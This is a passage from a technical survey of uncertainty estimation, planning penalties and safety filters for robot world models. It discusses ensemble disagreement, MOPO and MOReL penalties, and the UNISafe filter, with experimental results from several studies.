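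The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, and the coverage from a single small set can be well below the target. With 30 recordings and a target of 90%, the settings for the real-robot Jenga experiment, there is about a 4% chance that the threshold covers less than 80% of familiar recordings. With 500 recordings, the true coverage is usually within two percentage points of the target.

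This calibration limits false alarms on familiar data, but it does not guarantee that the detector catches unfamiliar steps. A detector that scored every step at random would satisfy the same limit, yet it would flag unfamiliar steps no more often than familiar ones. The limit also assumes that new data come from the same source as the calibration recordings. This may not hold during planning, because the planner picks action sequences for their low predicted cost.

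To see how much the threshold matters, Seo and colleagues moved it by 0.3 in each direction. (With ten predictors, the divergence can't exceed $\log 10\approx 2.3$.)

| Threshold | Safe states judged safe | Unsafe states judged unsafe | Balanced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 lower | 85% | 96% | 0.90 |
| Calibrated | 93% | 95% | 0.94 |
| 0.3 higher | 98% | 43% | 0.71 |

Raising the threshold does far more harm than lowering it. It lets more than half of the unsafe states pass, so many unfamiliar steps must score only slightly higher than familiar ones. The calibrated value works well here, but calibration used no unfamiliar steps and so could not test how well the threshold detects them. The same rule could put the threshold in the wrong place on another task.

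### The right order and the wrong size

A threshold works as long as the scores are in the right order. If a planner instead subtracts the score from a predicted reward, its size matters too, because a score ten times too small hardly changes the plan.

Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, checked both on a published model of a four-legged robot. The model predicts physical quantities such as joint positions rather than latent states from images. It has five ensemble members, and its developers use the disagreement among these members as a penalty when training a policy. Singh compared this disagreement with the model's real errors on ten 20-second recordings.

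Disagreement ranked the errors well, and better than counting steps did. Over 100 predicted steps, its rank correlation with error was 0.90.

The disagreement was far too small compared with the actual errors. If it were a correct standard deviation for Gaussian errors, about 68% of errors would be smaller than the disagreement. Only 16% were after one step, and only 4.6% were over 100 steps. The average error after one step was 8.3 times the disagreement, when it should have been 0.8 times.

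Singh found several reasons why the five members disagree too little. They share 89% of their parameters, so they can differ only in what they predict from the same internal state. The software also feeds the average prediction back to all five members after each step, so they all start the next step from the same place and their disagreement can't accumulate the way the error does. When each member continued from its own prediction instead, the share of errors within one standard deviation rose from 4.6% to 33%. In Singh's own models, the disagreement among independently trained members was closer to the right size but still too small.

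Each member also predicts its own noise, and that estimate had collapsed to almost nothing. During training, the software draws a random sample from the predicted Gaussian and compares it with the real outcome $y$. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected squared error is

$$(\mu-y)^2+\sigma^2 ,$$

which is lowest at $\sigma=0$ however noisy the world is. The robot's penalty doesn't use this noise estimate, so the collapse does no direct harm there. It would ruin the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which would then treat every small difference as full disagreement. Seo and colleagues train their ensemble with a likelihood loss, which penalises a predicted noise level that is too low as well as one that is too high.

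A single constant factor would not correct the size of the disagreement, because the factor needed grows from 6.6 for one step to 31 for 100 steps. Using a separate factor for each horizon gave the right share of errors within one standard deviation, but large errors remained too common. Over 100 steps, 84% of errors were within two standard deviations instead of 95%. Even the one-standard-deviation correction was unreliable on recordings a model had not seen in training.

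The study covers a single robot, gait and dataset, and nobody knows which recordings the published model was trained on. Singh also didn't train a policy, so the study doesn't measure how much a penalty that is too small would harm one. The specific factors probably won't carry over to other models. Checking size and order separately is still worthwhile, because a high rank correlation can completely hide an error in size.

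### When the image is at fault

The ensemble and density scores all depend on a reliable starting latent state. If glare hits the camera or a sensor fails, the rollout starts from a bad state. Zollicoffer and colleagues address this case with a method whose code they released as WISER.

One method for robots with several sensors measures surprise, which is how much a new observation changes the world model's estimate of the latent state. The model predicts a distribution over the next latent state from its memory of the past, then forms a second distribution after it receives the observation. Surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. In tests, it rose with the amount of noise. The method searches for a subset of sensors with low surprise and ignores the rest. Because a missing sensor also raises the surprise in an ordinary model, the method switches off random sensors during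 training.

With a single camera, the software has nothing to switch to, so it uses the reconstruction error described above. A frame with a low error goes straight to the model. If the error is too high, the software first tries to clean the frame. If that fails, it rejects the frame and continues from the model's own prediction.

They tested both versions in driving simulators with noise, glare, occlusion and other faults, and report better scores than the unmodified agent. In the tests with several sensors, at least one sensor always worked. They also tested the single-camera version on Cosmos, a video prediction model, with 75% of the input frames corrupted. A combined video-quality score rose from 0.755 to 0.810, but this test measured the generated video and involved no robot control.

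Surprise indicates that the observation and the prediction disagree, but not which of them is wrong. If the robot arm presses against a cupboard and the model predicts that it will pass through, the camera image is correct and the prediction is wrong. A rule that favours the sensors with the least surprise would then select whichever sensor best matched the wrong prediction. The experiments corrupted the observations but did not change the rules of the simulated world, so they don't test this case.

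A planner also can't use surprise to compare candidate plans, because the observation arrives only after the robot has acted.

### Familiar steps that the model gets wrong

Even a detector that flags every unfamiliar step would miss errors on familiar ones. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tracked ensemble disagreement along 50-step rollouts in four simulated movement tasks. Their world model, like the one Seo and colleagues build on, is the type used in Dreamer, a system that trains a policy inside its own predictions. To measure the real error, Berger and colleagues decoded the predicted latent states into body positions and ran the same actions in the simulator.

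The error grew along the rollout from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. The disagreement stayed low from familiar states, while from unfamiliar ones it began high but soon fell to the same level. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the model drawing its predictions towards regions with plenty of data, as with the car that reappears on free ground. The predicted rewards were also too high, apparently because those regions contain many examples of successful movement.

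Part of the fall in disagreement may come from choosing the states with the highest disagreement as the unfamiliar starts, since extreme scores tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This doesn't explain why disagreement never rose in the rollouts from familiar states.

Singh's rank correlation of 0.90 comes from a different type of model, so it need not conflict with these results. Singh's model predicts physical quantities directly, and Berger and colleagues found that such a model becomes unstable when it starts from an unfamiliar state, with high disagreement and growing error. A good ranking in one type of model is therefore no evidence that disagreement works in the other.

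When a rollout starts in an unfamiliar state, it helps to keep the warning even if later steps look familiar. Seo and colleagues' safety value does this because it depends on the worst moment along the rollout, but it can't help if no step is flagged as unfamiliar. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) compares seventeen ways of estimating uncertainty from a model's predictions, and reports that they hardly responded or moved in the wrong direction when a rollout drifted or the world changed. It proposes learning a measure of uncertainty as part of the prediction and letting it accumulate along the rollout.

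Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a step can count as familiar and still have an imprecise or biased prediction. This can happen with any amount of data if the camera doesn't show something that affects the outcome. Suppose a robot pushes opaque cups, and in the recordings half of them are empty and slide 15 cm while the other half are full and slide 5 cm. The models in an ensemble trained on these recordings will all predict a slide of roughly 10 cm. The starting image, the push and the predicted position of the cup all look familiar, and subtracting the expected randomness lowers the unfamiliarity score further. Yet the prediction is about 5 cm off for every cup.

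## Adding a penalty for unfamiliar states to the planning cost

A planner can use unfamiliarity scores to choose between plans by adding the score of every predicted step to a plan's cost:

$$\hat C(u)+w\,N(u),\qquad N(u)=\sum_{k=1}^{H}n_k(u).$$

Here $\hat C(u)$ is the predicted goal cost of plan $u$, and $n_k(u)$ is the unfamiliarity of its $k$-th step, which can be estimated with an autoencoder, a density model or an ensemble. The designer has to choose the weight $w$. The planner can still choose an unfamiliar plan, but only if its predicted goal cost is low enough to offset the penalty.

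### Choosing the weight

Suppose a planner compares three plans for moving a cup. The first is a shortcut unlike anything in the recordings, the second is a mostly familiar detour, and the third barely moves the arm.

| Plan | Goal cost | Unfamiliarity | Total at $w=0$ | Total at $w=0.5$ | Total at $w=5$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 0.10 | 0.9 | **0.10** | 0.55 | 4.60 |
| Detour | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.30 | **0.35** | 0.80 |
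| Barely move | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.60** |

Without a penalty, the planner chooses the shortcut. With a penalty weight of 0.5 it chooses the detour, and with a weight of 5 it chooses a plan that hardly moves the arm. Replanning may not help in the last case, because the arm is still close to where it started and the planning problem is nearly the same.

The planner chooses the detour for any weight between 0.25 and 3, but this range depends on the scale of the scores. If the scores were all ten times smaller, the range would be 2.5 to 30, and the planner would choose the shortcut at a weight of 0.5. In Singh's legged-robot model, disagreement fell further short of the real error as rollouts got longer, so a weight that suits short plans may be too low for long ones.

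Adding up the scores also discards information about how they are distributed across steps. One step with a score of 0.9 adds the same penalty as nine steps with 0.1 each, though the single step may be a jump through a wall. If all members of an ensemble make the same error, its score is zero, so no weight can penalise it.

### Penalties and cut-offs in offline reinforcement learning

The penalty comes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings without any new trials. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, let a policy practise in a learned model and lower its reward wherever the model may be wrong:

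$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a).$$

At each simulated step, the model may predict the wrong next state, which adds an error to the return equal to the discounted difference in value between the predicted state and the real one. Suppose the model's error is at most $u(s,a)$ and the difference in value is at most $c\,u(s,a)$. If $\lambda=\gamma c$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the penalty $\lambda u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the error in the return, so the penalised return in the model can't exceed the real return. For rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, $\lambda$ is 99, and an error estimate of 0.01 cancels almost all of the largest possible reward for a step.

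The same reasoning works for a planner. If $w\,N(u)$ is at least as large as the cost gap in either direction for every candidate, then for the chosen plan $\hat u$ and any other candidate $v$,

$$C(\hat u)\le\hat C(\hat u)+wN(\hat u)\le\hat C(v)+wN(v)\le C(v)+2wN(v).$$

Adding a penalty changes the bound on the loss from twice the largest cost gap among all candidates to one that depends on the unfamiliarity of a single good plan. Badly mispredicted plans then do no harm as long as their unfamiliarity scores are high enough. Yu and colleagues prove the equivalent result for policies.

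The guarantee requires a score that never underestimates the error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is not guaranteed to meet this condition. They train several models, each of which predicts its own noise, and use the largest predicted noise as $u$. They let the user choose $\lambda$. Most later versions use ensemble disagreement instead, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). This is probably an improvement, since predicted noise did clearly worse than disagreement in the car test by Seo and colleagues.

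The penalty usually helped. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on twelve datasets recorded from simulated walking and running robots, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and an expert 100. MOPO averaged 36.7, compared with 23.5 for MBPO, the penalty-free algorithm it builds on. MOPO did better on eleven of the datasets but much worse on the twelfth (23.7 against 56.0), though MBPO's results there varied widely between training runs.

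A moderate penalty still lets a robot go beyond the behavior in the recordings. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to learn to run at a 30-degree angle using only recordings from when it was learning to run straight ahead. The best recorded run would have earned 2,312 under the new reward. MOPO's policy earned 2,531, and MBPO's earned 14.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, use a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. They train four models and compute the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, the step counts as unknown, and the simulated robot moves to a state that it can never leave, with a large negative reward. With a threshold of 0.5 on the total score, this rule would reject the shortcut in the example even if its goal cost were zero.

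Yu and colleagues see an advantage in the gradual version because it lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. The published scores don't show which version is better. On the same twelve sets of recordings, MOReL averaged 64.4, far above MOPO, but MOPO scored higher on all four sets for one of the three robots. The two methods also differ in how they measure uncertainty and train the policy.

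A softer cut-off ends the rollout, as *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, with zero reward from then on. Ending early penalizes unfamiliar states if the robot would otherwise have earned positive rewards. But a goal-image planner that adds up the distance to the goal at every step would favor unfamiliar states if stopping there added no further cost, so its cut-off needs an explicit high cost.

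### An autoencoder score inside CEM

The offline methods use the penalty while training a policy, but Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, apply it during planning. They train a variational autoencoder on the latent states of DINO-WM's training images. During planning, the autoencoder reconstructs every predicted latent state, and CEM adds the weighted reconstruction errors to the distance from the goal. The predictor and encoder are unchanged.

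They tested this on three simulated tasks in which a robot arm pushes a pile of particles, pushes a rope, or picks up and places a cloth. Each action is a whole movement from one point to another, so a single prediction can cover a large change in the scene. They deliberately kept the training sets small, with 100 random trajectories of 20 frames for the particles, 1,000 of 20 frames for the rope, and 100 of five frames for the cloth.

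The table shows the final distance from the goal shape (lower is better), averaged over five scenes per task. A penalty weight of zero is plain DINO-WM.

| Task | Weight 0 | Weight 0.125 | Weight 0.25 | Weight 0.375 | Weight 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Particles | 0.391 | 0.422 | **0.362** | 0.366 | 0.388 |
| Rope | 1.394 | **1.014** | 1.146 | 1.168 | 1.297 |
| Cloth | 9.228 | 7.401 | **5.372** | 8.246 | 6.109 |

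Jing and Boularias report that the penalty reduced the distance from 0.391 to 0.362 on the particles, from 1.394 to 1.014 on the rope and from 9.228 to 5.372 on the cloth. These figures match the results for the best penalty weight on each task in their comparison. Picking the best of several noisy results exaggerates the penalty's benefit, but a single weight of 0.25 would have done nearly as well here. It would have reduced the distance by 7%, 18% and 42%, compared with 7%, 27% and 42% for the best weights.

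The effect of the weight is uneven. On the cloth, the distance falls to 5.4, rises to 8.2 and then falls to 6.1, which looks more like noise from five scenes than a pattern. But eleven of the twelve results with a penalty beat plain DINO-WM, which comes last on two of the three tasks. If the weight had no effect, plain DINO-WM would come last on at least two tasks about one time in ten. The evidence therefore favours the penalty, but not strongly.

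Jing and Boularias suggest that large weights let the penalty override the goal, as in the example with a weight of 5. They also suggest that the best weight depends on the model, since a model whose predictions always reconstruct poorly may need a smaller one. The penalty affects the choice of plan only when the reconstruction scores differ between plans, because equally poor scores would add the same amount to each total.

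They also decoded some rollouts into images, and the predictions looked closer to what happened when the penalty was used. This is the hoped-for effect, but they give no figures for the cost gap. The penalty also misses jumps like that of the escaping car, because the autoencoder receives only the predicted state.

### A second check on the end state

*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* takes a different approach with a planner called LEAP. It adds a second measure of success to the cost instead of a measure of unfamiliarity. A small network, the decoder, converts each predicted latent state of LeWorldModel into numbers that describe the scene, such as positions. The planner then minimises

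$$\|\hat z_H-z_g\|_2^2+10\,E_{\text{terminal}},$$

where $E_{\text{terminal}}$ is the mean squared difference between the goal's numbers and the decoded numbers for the last two predicted states. Neither term can be negative, so a low total means that both are low.

LEAP uses one Push-T search to illustrate the problem. CEM lowered the latent cost to 4.40, below the 4.75 of an expert's plan, while its largest action grew to 2.32 times the expert's largest. LEAP projects each finished plan back to the admissible range, recomputes its cost, and then picks the lowest-cost plan. Its gradient-based search starts from the output of a network trained on recorded trajectories.

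Over 100 trials per task, LEAP and CEM had these success rates with the same LeWorldModel weights:

| Planner | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | Two-Room | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CEM | 88% | 62% | 75% | 85% | 77.5% |
| LEAP | 90% | 100% | 89% | 100% | 94.8% |

Most of this gain probably comes from parts of LEAP other than the second check. In a separate test with 50 trials per task, CEM averaged 77.0% and LEAP 96.5%. LEAP without the check, but with the same starting plans, optimiser and projection, reached 91.0%. The check accounts for 5.5 of the 19.5 points, or 11 trials out of 200. Starting from a learned suggestion may well account for much of the rest, but the team didn't test that separately.

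The weight is hard to choose here too. At weights of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, average success was 91.0%, 93.5%, 93.0%, 88.5%, 89.0% and 96.5%, respectively. On Reacher, weights of 1 and 3 reduced success from 86% to 68%, while a weight of 10 raised it to 92%. The team attributes this to the two terms pulling the search towards different local optima. Another term, which penalised movement between the last two predicted states, raised the average to 94.5% on its own but lowered it from 96.5% to 94.0% when added to the full cost.

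LEAP also doesn't protect against a convincing wrong prediction. If the model predicts that a dot passes through a wall and lands on the goal, the decoder will decode the goal's position from the predicted state, and both terms will be close to zero. The team doesn't claim that either term, or the projection, shows that a plan lies within the data support. The check may instead help by correcting a poorly shaped latent cost, much as Singh's decoded positions did on Two-Room. The check also needs the goal as a list of numbers, which a photograph of the goal doesn't provide.

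### A smaller gap with a higher penalty

If a penalty works as intended, the model's predictions should become more accurate as the penalty's weight rises. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty for Efficient Offline World Model Training* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) reports this effect when training policies in simulation for ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. The paper used a version of MOPO that *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work on Real Robots* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) had adapted to PPO, a standard policy-training algorithm. The reward penalty was the disagreement among five prediction heads.

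As the penalty's weight rose from zero, the policy visited states where the model was less uncertain and earned less reward in the model. The gap between its reward in the model and its reward in the simulator also shrank. This is direct evidence that the penalty reduces over-optimism, although it comes from policy training rather than MPC.

A larger penalty weight can shrink the cost gap and still make behaviour worse. Suppose the true costs of the three plans in the example are 0.70 for the shortcut, 0.35 for the detour and 0.60 for barely moving. Raising the weight from 0 to 0.5 switches the chosen plan from the shortcut to the detour, which reduces the gap from 0.60 to 0.05 and the true cost from 0.70 to 0.35. Raising it to 5 switches the plan to barely moving, which reduces the gap to zero but increases the true cost to 0.60. Choosing a weight requires measuring real outcomes as well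 as the gap.

Zymla and colleagues mainly study a cut-off for training the world model itself. Training feeds the model its own predictions for up to 32 steps, but stops a rollout early once the disagreement passes a threshold. Rollouts start short and get longer as the model improves. The resulting model was as accurate as one trained with a fixed 32 steps, while training computed about 72% fewer rollout steps. Its error over 160 steps was slightly lower (0.389 against 0.429).

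In an extra test, they replayed the same sequence of rollout lengths without checking the disagreement, and the model became just as accurate. The gain therefore came from lengthening the rollouts gradually, and the disagreement determined how quickly they lengthened. They also saw no clear difference between policies trained in this model and those trained in the fixed-horizon one.

### When the penalty causes more collisions

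A penalty can also make a robot less safe. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10 by 10 metre arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot's lidar uses laser beams to measure 32 distances at a time. Its planner compares 50 ten-step action sequences and minimises the distance to the goal plus a weighted risk term.

Wang tried four risk terms with the same model and planner: the disagreement between predictions, the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 labelled examples to predict collisions, the shortest distance to an obstacle along the plan, and the time until the robot would come too close to one. The table gives the share of 200 episodes that ended in a collision.

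| Weight | Disagreement | Collision predictor | Distance to obstacles | Time to collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 4% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 1% | 11% |

With a rising penalty on disagreement, collisions increased from 26% to 34%. Wang attributes this to disagreement often being high in open parts of the arena that the data cover thinly, while obstacles the robot had already observed, including moving ones, were fairly predictable. A planner that avoids disagreement may therefore move from open ground into a narrow passage between obstacles, where the predictions agree but a small error causes a crash.

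The correlations only partly support this explanation. Over about 50,000 states, the correlation between disagreement and closeness to an obstacle was 0.108. It was 0.21 near fixed obstacles and −0.06 near moving ones. Wang attributes the extra collisions to the negative value, but a correlation that weak is little help in predicting which way a planner will move. It does show that disagreement is almost useless for finding obstacles.

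The increase from 26% to 34% is also uncertain. If the two sets of 200 episodes were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Both sets used the same starting positions, so a paired test could be more sensitive, but Wang's reported test instead compares disagreement with the collision predictor, where the difference (34% against 14%) is clear. The starting rate of 26% also doesn't match any of the four models in the study's other comparison, which collided in 12%, 14%, 18% and 38% of episodes.

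A defender of the penalty can reply that unpredictability is different from danger. The planning cost in this study includes the distance to the goal but nothing about obstacles. Even with a perfect model, the planner could choose a plan that ends in a collision if that plan's predicted position was closest to the goal. A penalty for unfamiliar steps is meant to keep the planner from relying on wrong predictions, and it can't add a goal that the cost leaves out, such as avoiding obstacles.

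Suppose one route crosses open ground with a disagreement of 0.3 and a collision risk of 5%, while another passes between moving obstacles with a disagreement of 0.1 and a collision risk of 20%. If both routes are the same length, the penalty makes the planner choose the more dangerous one. Adding the collision risk to the cost would solve this. The planner could still use disagreement to decide how far to trust the predicted risk.

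The successful alternatives add information about danger directly to the cost. The distance term compares each predicted position with a map of the obstacles' current positions. It identifies collisions perfectly in Wang's data because the simulator defines a collision by the distance to an obstacle. The collision predictor is easier to transfer to other tasks, but it needs recorded collisions to learn from.

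Wang limits the claim to robots that see only part of their surroundings and face sudden costs such as collisions. Wang expects uncertainty penalties to behave more sensibly where the robot observes everything and costs change smoothly. The study didn't test camera images. Its planner also searches far less than CEM with thousands of candidates, so it has fewer chances to exploit the model's errors, which leaves less for a penalty to correct.

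Wang recommends checking on held-out data whether a score is higher in the cases that go wrong before using it as a risk penalty. This is sensible, but the check has to match the penalty's purpose. The score should rise with the collision rate if the penalty is meant to prevent collisions, and with the cost gap if it is meant to correct an over-optimistic planner.

### Uncertainty as a reason to look

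Sometimes a planner should prefer an uncertain plan. If a robot has to reach a fridge it can't see, turning towards an unseen part of the kitchen has an uncertain outcome, but the next camera image may show where the fridge is. A penalty on that uncertainty would discourage the robot from looking there.

*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) therefore subtracts uncertainty from the planning cost. For each candidate plan, its predictor samples ten possible futures instead of outputting a single one, and CEM minimises their distance to the goal minus $\beta$ times their variance. This amounts to a negative weight in the formula at the start of this section.

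They tested the idea in Robocasa's simulated kitchens, using 39 episodes grouped by how much of the goal the robot could see at the start. The table gives the number of successes.

| Goal visible at the start | LeWorldModel | Samples, no bonus | Samples, with bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50–80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80–95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
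| Over 95% | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

The bonus helped most when the goal was largely hidden, but this result comes from only six episodes. When the goal was fully visible, the bonus did not help and may have done slight harm. Most of the overall gain came from the new predictor, which raised successes from 13 to 29 without the bonus, and adding the bonus produced two more.

In a large maze with a limited view, the complete method reached the goal in 84% to 86% of trials, depending on the predictor version, compared with 64.5% for LeWorldModel. Giving LeWorldModel 20 times as many CEM candidates raised its success rate only to 74%, so a larger search doesn't explain the whole difference.

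These experiments favour exploration partly because a wrong guess does little harm. A robot that turns towards the wrong side of the kitchen can turn back, while one that tries an uncertain push may knock over a cup. The sources of uncertainty also differ. Even with unlimited recordings of kitchens, nobody could tell where the fridge is in a new one before looking, so a good predictor should give varied samples. An unfamiliar push is uncertain because the recordings don't show what it does.

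A planner could in principle reward the first kind of uncertainty and penalise the second, but it would need a separate score for each, because the variance of the samples can't serve as both. If the predictor's training data contain no collisions, all ten samples may show the arm passing through the cupboard, and their variance will be close to zero.

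## Safety filters that keep the robot where the model is reliable

A penalty on unfamiliar steps covers only steps within the planning horizon. A plan can end in a familiar state from which every further action soon leads somewhere unfamiliar, and its penalty will still be close to zero.

A safety filter can catch such dead ends. It takes an action proposed by a planner, a policy network or a person, and either allows it or replaces it with a fallback action. The choice depends on a learned estimate of the worst moment still to come, which may lie beyond the planning horizon.

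### A one-way corridor

Suppose a robot moves through four states in a row and can't turn back. Each state has a safety margin, which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The robot can stay in the first state indefinitely, but once it enters the second, it continues to the fourth whatever action it takes.

| State | Safety margin | Safety value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
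| 3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The safety value of a state is the lowest margin the robot will reach from that state onward if it acts as safely as possible. In the second state, the margin is still 0.6, but the value is −0.2 because failure is already unavoidable. The filter therefore has to block the step forward in the first state.

A planner with a two-step horizon computes margins of 0.6 and 0.3 from the first state and continues. When it replans in the second state, it computes the margin of −0.2, but no action avoids it. A three-step horizon would be enough here, but not in a longer corridor.

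*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem exists for every horizon. However far ahead a planner checks that its steps are familiar, there is some set of recordings for which it will still enter a state that hardly ever appears in them. This is true even if the planner knows the true dynamics and exactly how common each state is in the recordings.

### The safety Bellman equation

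Seo and colleagues compute safety values in the latent space of a world model. Their filter is called UNISafe. The safety margin $\ell(z)$ comes from a classifier that learns from recordings in which every time step has a label, safe or failed. The safety value then satisfies

$$V(z_t)=(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)+\gamma\,\min\Big\{\ell(z_t),\;\max_{a}V(\hat z_{t+1})\Big\}.$$

The term $\max_a V(\hat z_{t+1})$ is the safety value of the best next state that the robot can reach, according to the world model. The minimum keeps the lower of this value and the current margin, so good moments can't compensate for a bad one. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so with the margins as rewards it would give the second state 0.6 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.7, which makes the state look safe despite the negative margin.

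The remaining term, $(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z_t)$, mixes in a little of the current margin. The discount factor $\gamma$ is set slightly below one so that repeated updates converge to a single solution. If it is too low, the filter gives too little weight to future failures. With $\gamma=0.8$, the third state of the corridor gets a value of −0.10 and the second gets +0.04, so a filter with a threshold of zero would let the robot in. With $\gamma=0.9$, the second state gets −0.075, which is below the threshold. Seo and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training on their manipulation tasks.

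### Treating unfamiliar steps as failures

The equation relies on the world model's predictions, so a wrong prediction can make a dangerous action look safe, as with the car that reappears outside the obstacle. UNISafe therefore adds a number $u_t$ to the latent state, the ensemble's Jensen–Rényi divergence for the step that led there. It then replaces the margin with

$$\tilde\ell(z_t,u_t)=\min\big\{\ell(z_t),\;\kappa\,(\epsilon-u_t)\big\},$$

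where $\epsilon$ is the calibrated threshold and $\kappa$ a positive scaling factor. With $\kappa=1$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, a step with a divergence of 0.7 gets a margin of −0.2, even if the classifier sees nothing wrong. The −0.2 at the end of the corridor could arise in this way. The filter would then keep the robot out although no recording shows a failure there.

Seo and colleagues train the safety value by reinforcement learning inside the world model. Each simulated rollout starts from a recorded observation and runs for up to 30 steps in the manipulation tasks. A second network, the fallback policy, learns to choose the action with the highest safety value.

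When the robot is running, the filter predicts the next state $\tilde z'$ for the proposed action and applies this rule:

$$\text{action}=\begin{cases}\text{the proposed action} & \text{if } V(\tilde z')>\delta,\\ \text{the fallback action} & \text{if } V(\tilde z')\le\delta \text{ and its divergence is at most } \epsilon,\\ \text{stop and call a person} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $\delta$ is slightly above zero to leave some room for error. The last line covers the case where even the fallback action has an unfamiliar outcome. Stopping is safe only if the robot can stop, which it can't in the second state of the corridor.

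### Plucking a block from a stack

In a simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three so that the top block ended up on the bottom one. The training data were 3,000 safe and unsafe attempts by a Dreamer policy, and the same policy then proposed the actions in the test. Seo and colleagues ran it from 1,000 random starts with different filters:

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
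| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| UNISafe with ensemble variance | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

UNISafe's failure rate was ten percentage points lower than that of the filter that ignores uncertainty, but its success rate was only four points higher. Most of the avoided failures became unfinished attempts, which is a worthwhile improvement if a fallen block has serious consequences.

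The version that uses ensemble variance doesn't subtract the expected randomness. Its 18% failure rate is too close to 20% to count as better, and it left far more attempts unfinished. Subtracting the randomness seems to prevent many unnecessary interventions in block plucking, where contact makes outcomes less predictable than in the car test.

Seo and colleagues also varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, and tried a policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. The table gives failure rates, and its last column shows unfinished attempts under UNISafe.

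| Policy and blocks | No filter | Ignores uncertainty | UNISafe | Unfinished |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dreamer, varied blocks | 52% | 49% | 22% | 14% |
| Imitation, standard blocks | 44% | 51% | 15% | 28% |
| Imitation, varied blocks | 58% | 62% | 31% | 31% |

The imitation policy failed more often with the filter that ignores uncertainty than with no filter. A likely cause is the filter's fallback policy, which Seo and colleagues saw take over too late and then make abrupt movements that the model wrongly predicted to be safe.

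They also compared the filter with a penalty by training a policy with LOMPO, which lowers the reward for steps with high disagreement, much as MOPO does, but works from images. This policy failed in 63% of attempts on the standard blocks and 95% on the varied ones. Adding UNISafe reduced these rates to 26% and 36%, though it left 33% and 23% of attempts unfinished. Seo and colleagues conclude that a soft penalty isn't enough for safety. The result only partly supports this, because they tried a single penalty weight and because the filter learned from failure labels while the policy learned from task rewards.

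### Jenga on a real arm

For the hardware test, a Franka arm had to pull a block out of a Jenga tower and place it on top. The training data were 720 recordings: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that didn't touch the tower. Most ways a tower can collapse are therefore missing from the data.

The team took 50 recordings that had ended in a collapse and replayed their actions through each filter. The tower fell in 8% of the replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that ignores uncertainty. UNISafe replaced 19% of the actions, and the other filter replaced 8%. The team had even given the other filter a stricter threshold (0.2 instead of 0.05) to compensate for its inflated safety values.

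The difference is far too large to be chance, although with 50 replays UNISafe's true failure rate could be from about 2% to 19%. But the replayed actions are fixed changes in the gripper's pose, so once the filter has moved the gripper elsewhere, a push that toppled the tower in the recording may miss it. Also, only collapses counted as failures, so a filter that froze the arm would have scored perfectly.

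A separate trial with a person steering the arm addresses this second problem. The person could tilt and pull blocks freely, and UNISafe intervened when the movements became erratic. This trial was only a demonstration, and no success rates are given for it.

All these tests used one arrangement of blocks. The filter kept working when the team changed the colour of the target block, and it stopped the arm when they changed the scene more drastically. The filter can detect that a completely different arrangement is unfamiliar, but it can't reliably protect a tower arranged that way.

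### Staying familiar without failure labels

UNISafe builds on earlier methods that learn only from the data's coverage. Kang and colleagues' Lyapunov density model scores an action by the least familiar moment that must follow it:

$$G(s_0,a_0)=\min_{a_1,a_2,\dots}\;\max_{t\ge 0}\;\big[-\log P(s_t,a_t)\big],$$

where $P$ is the density of a state and action in the training data. This is a safety value with its sign flipped, with the log density as the margin. In the corridor, it would flag the step into the second state.

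The name refers to Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to show that a system can stay near a chosen resting point. Here the aim is instead to stay in regions that the training data covers well. If $G$ is exact, a robot that keeps $G$ below a limit can always stay in states where the data density is above a corresponding threshold.

In practice a network has to learn $G$, which weakens the guarantee. For a discount factor of 0.99 and a required probability of 0.1, Kang and colleagues' bound falls to about 0.002 after 100 steps, even before accounting for errors in the learned networks.

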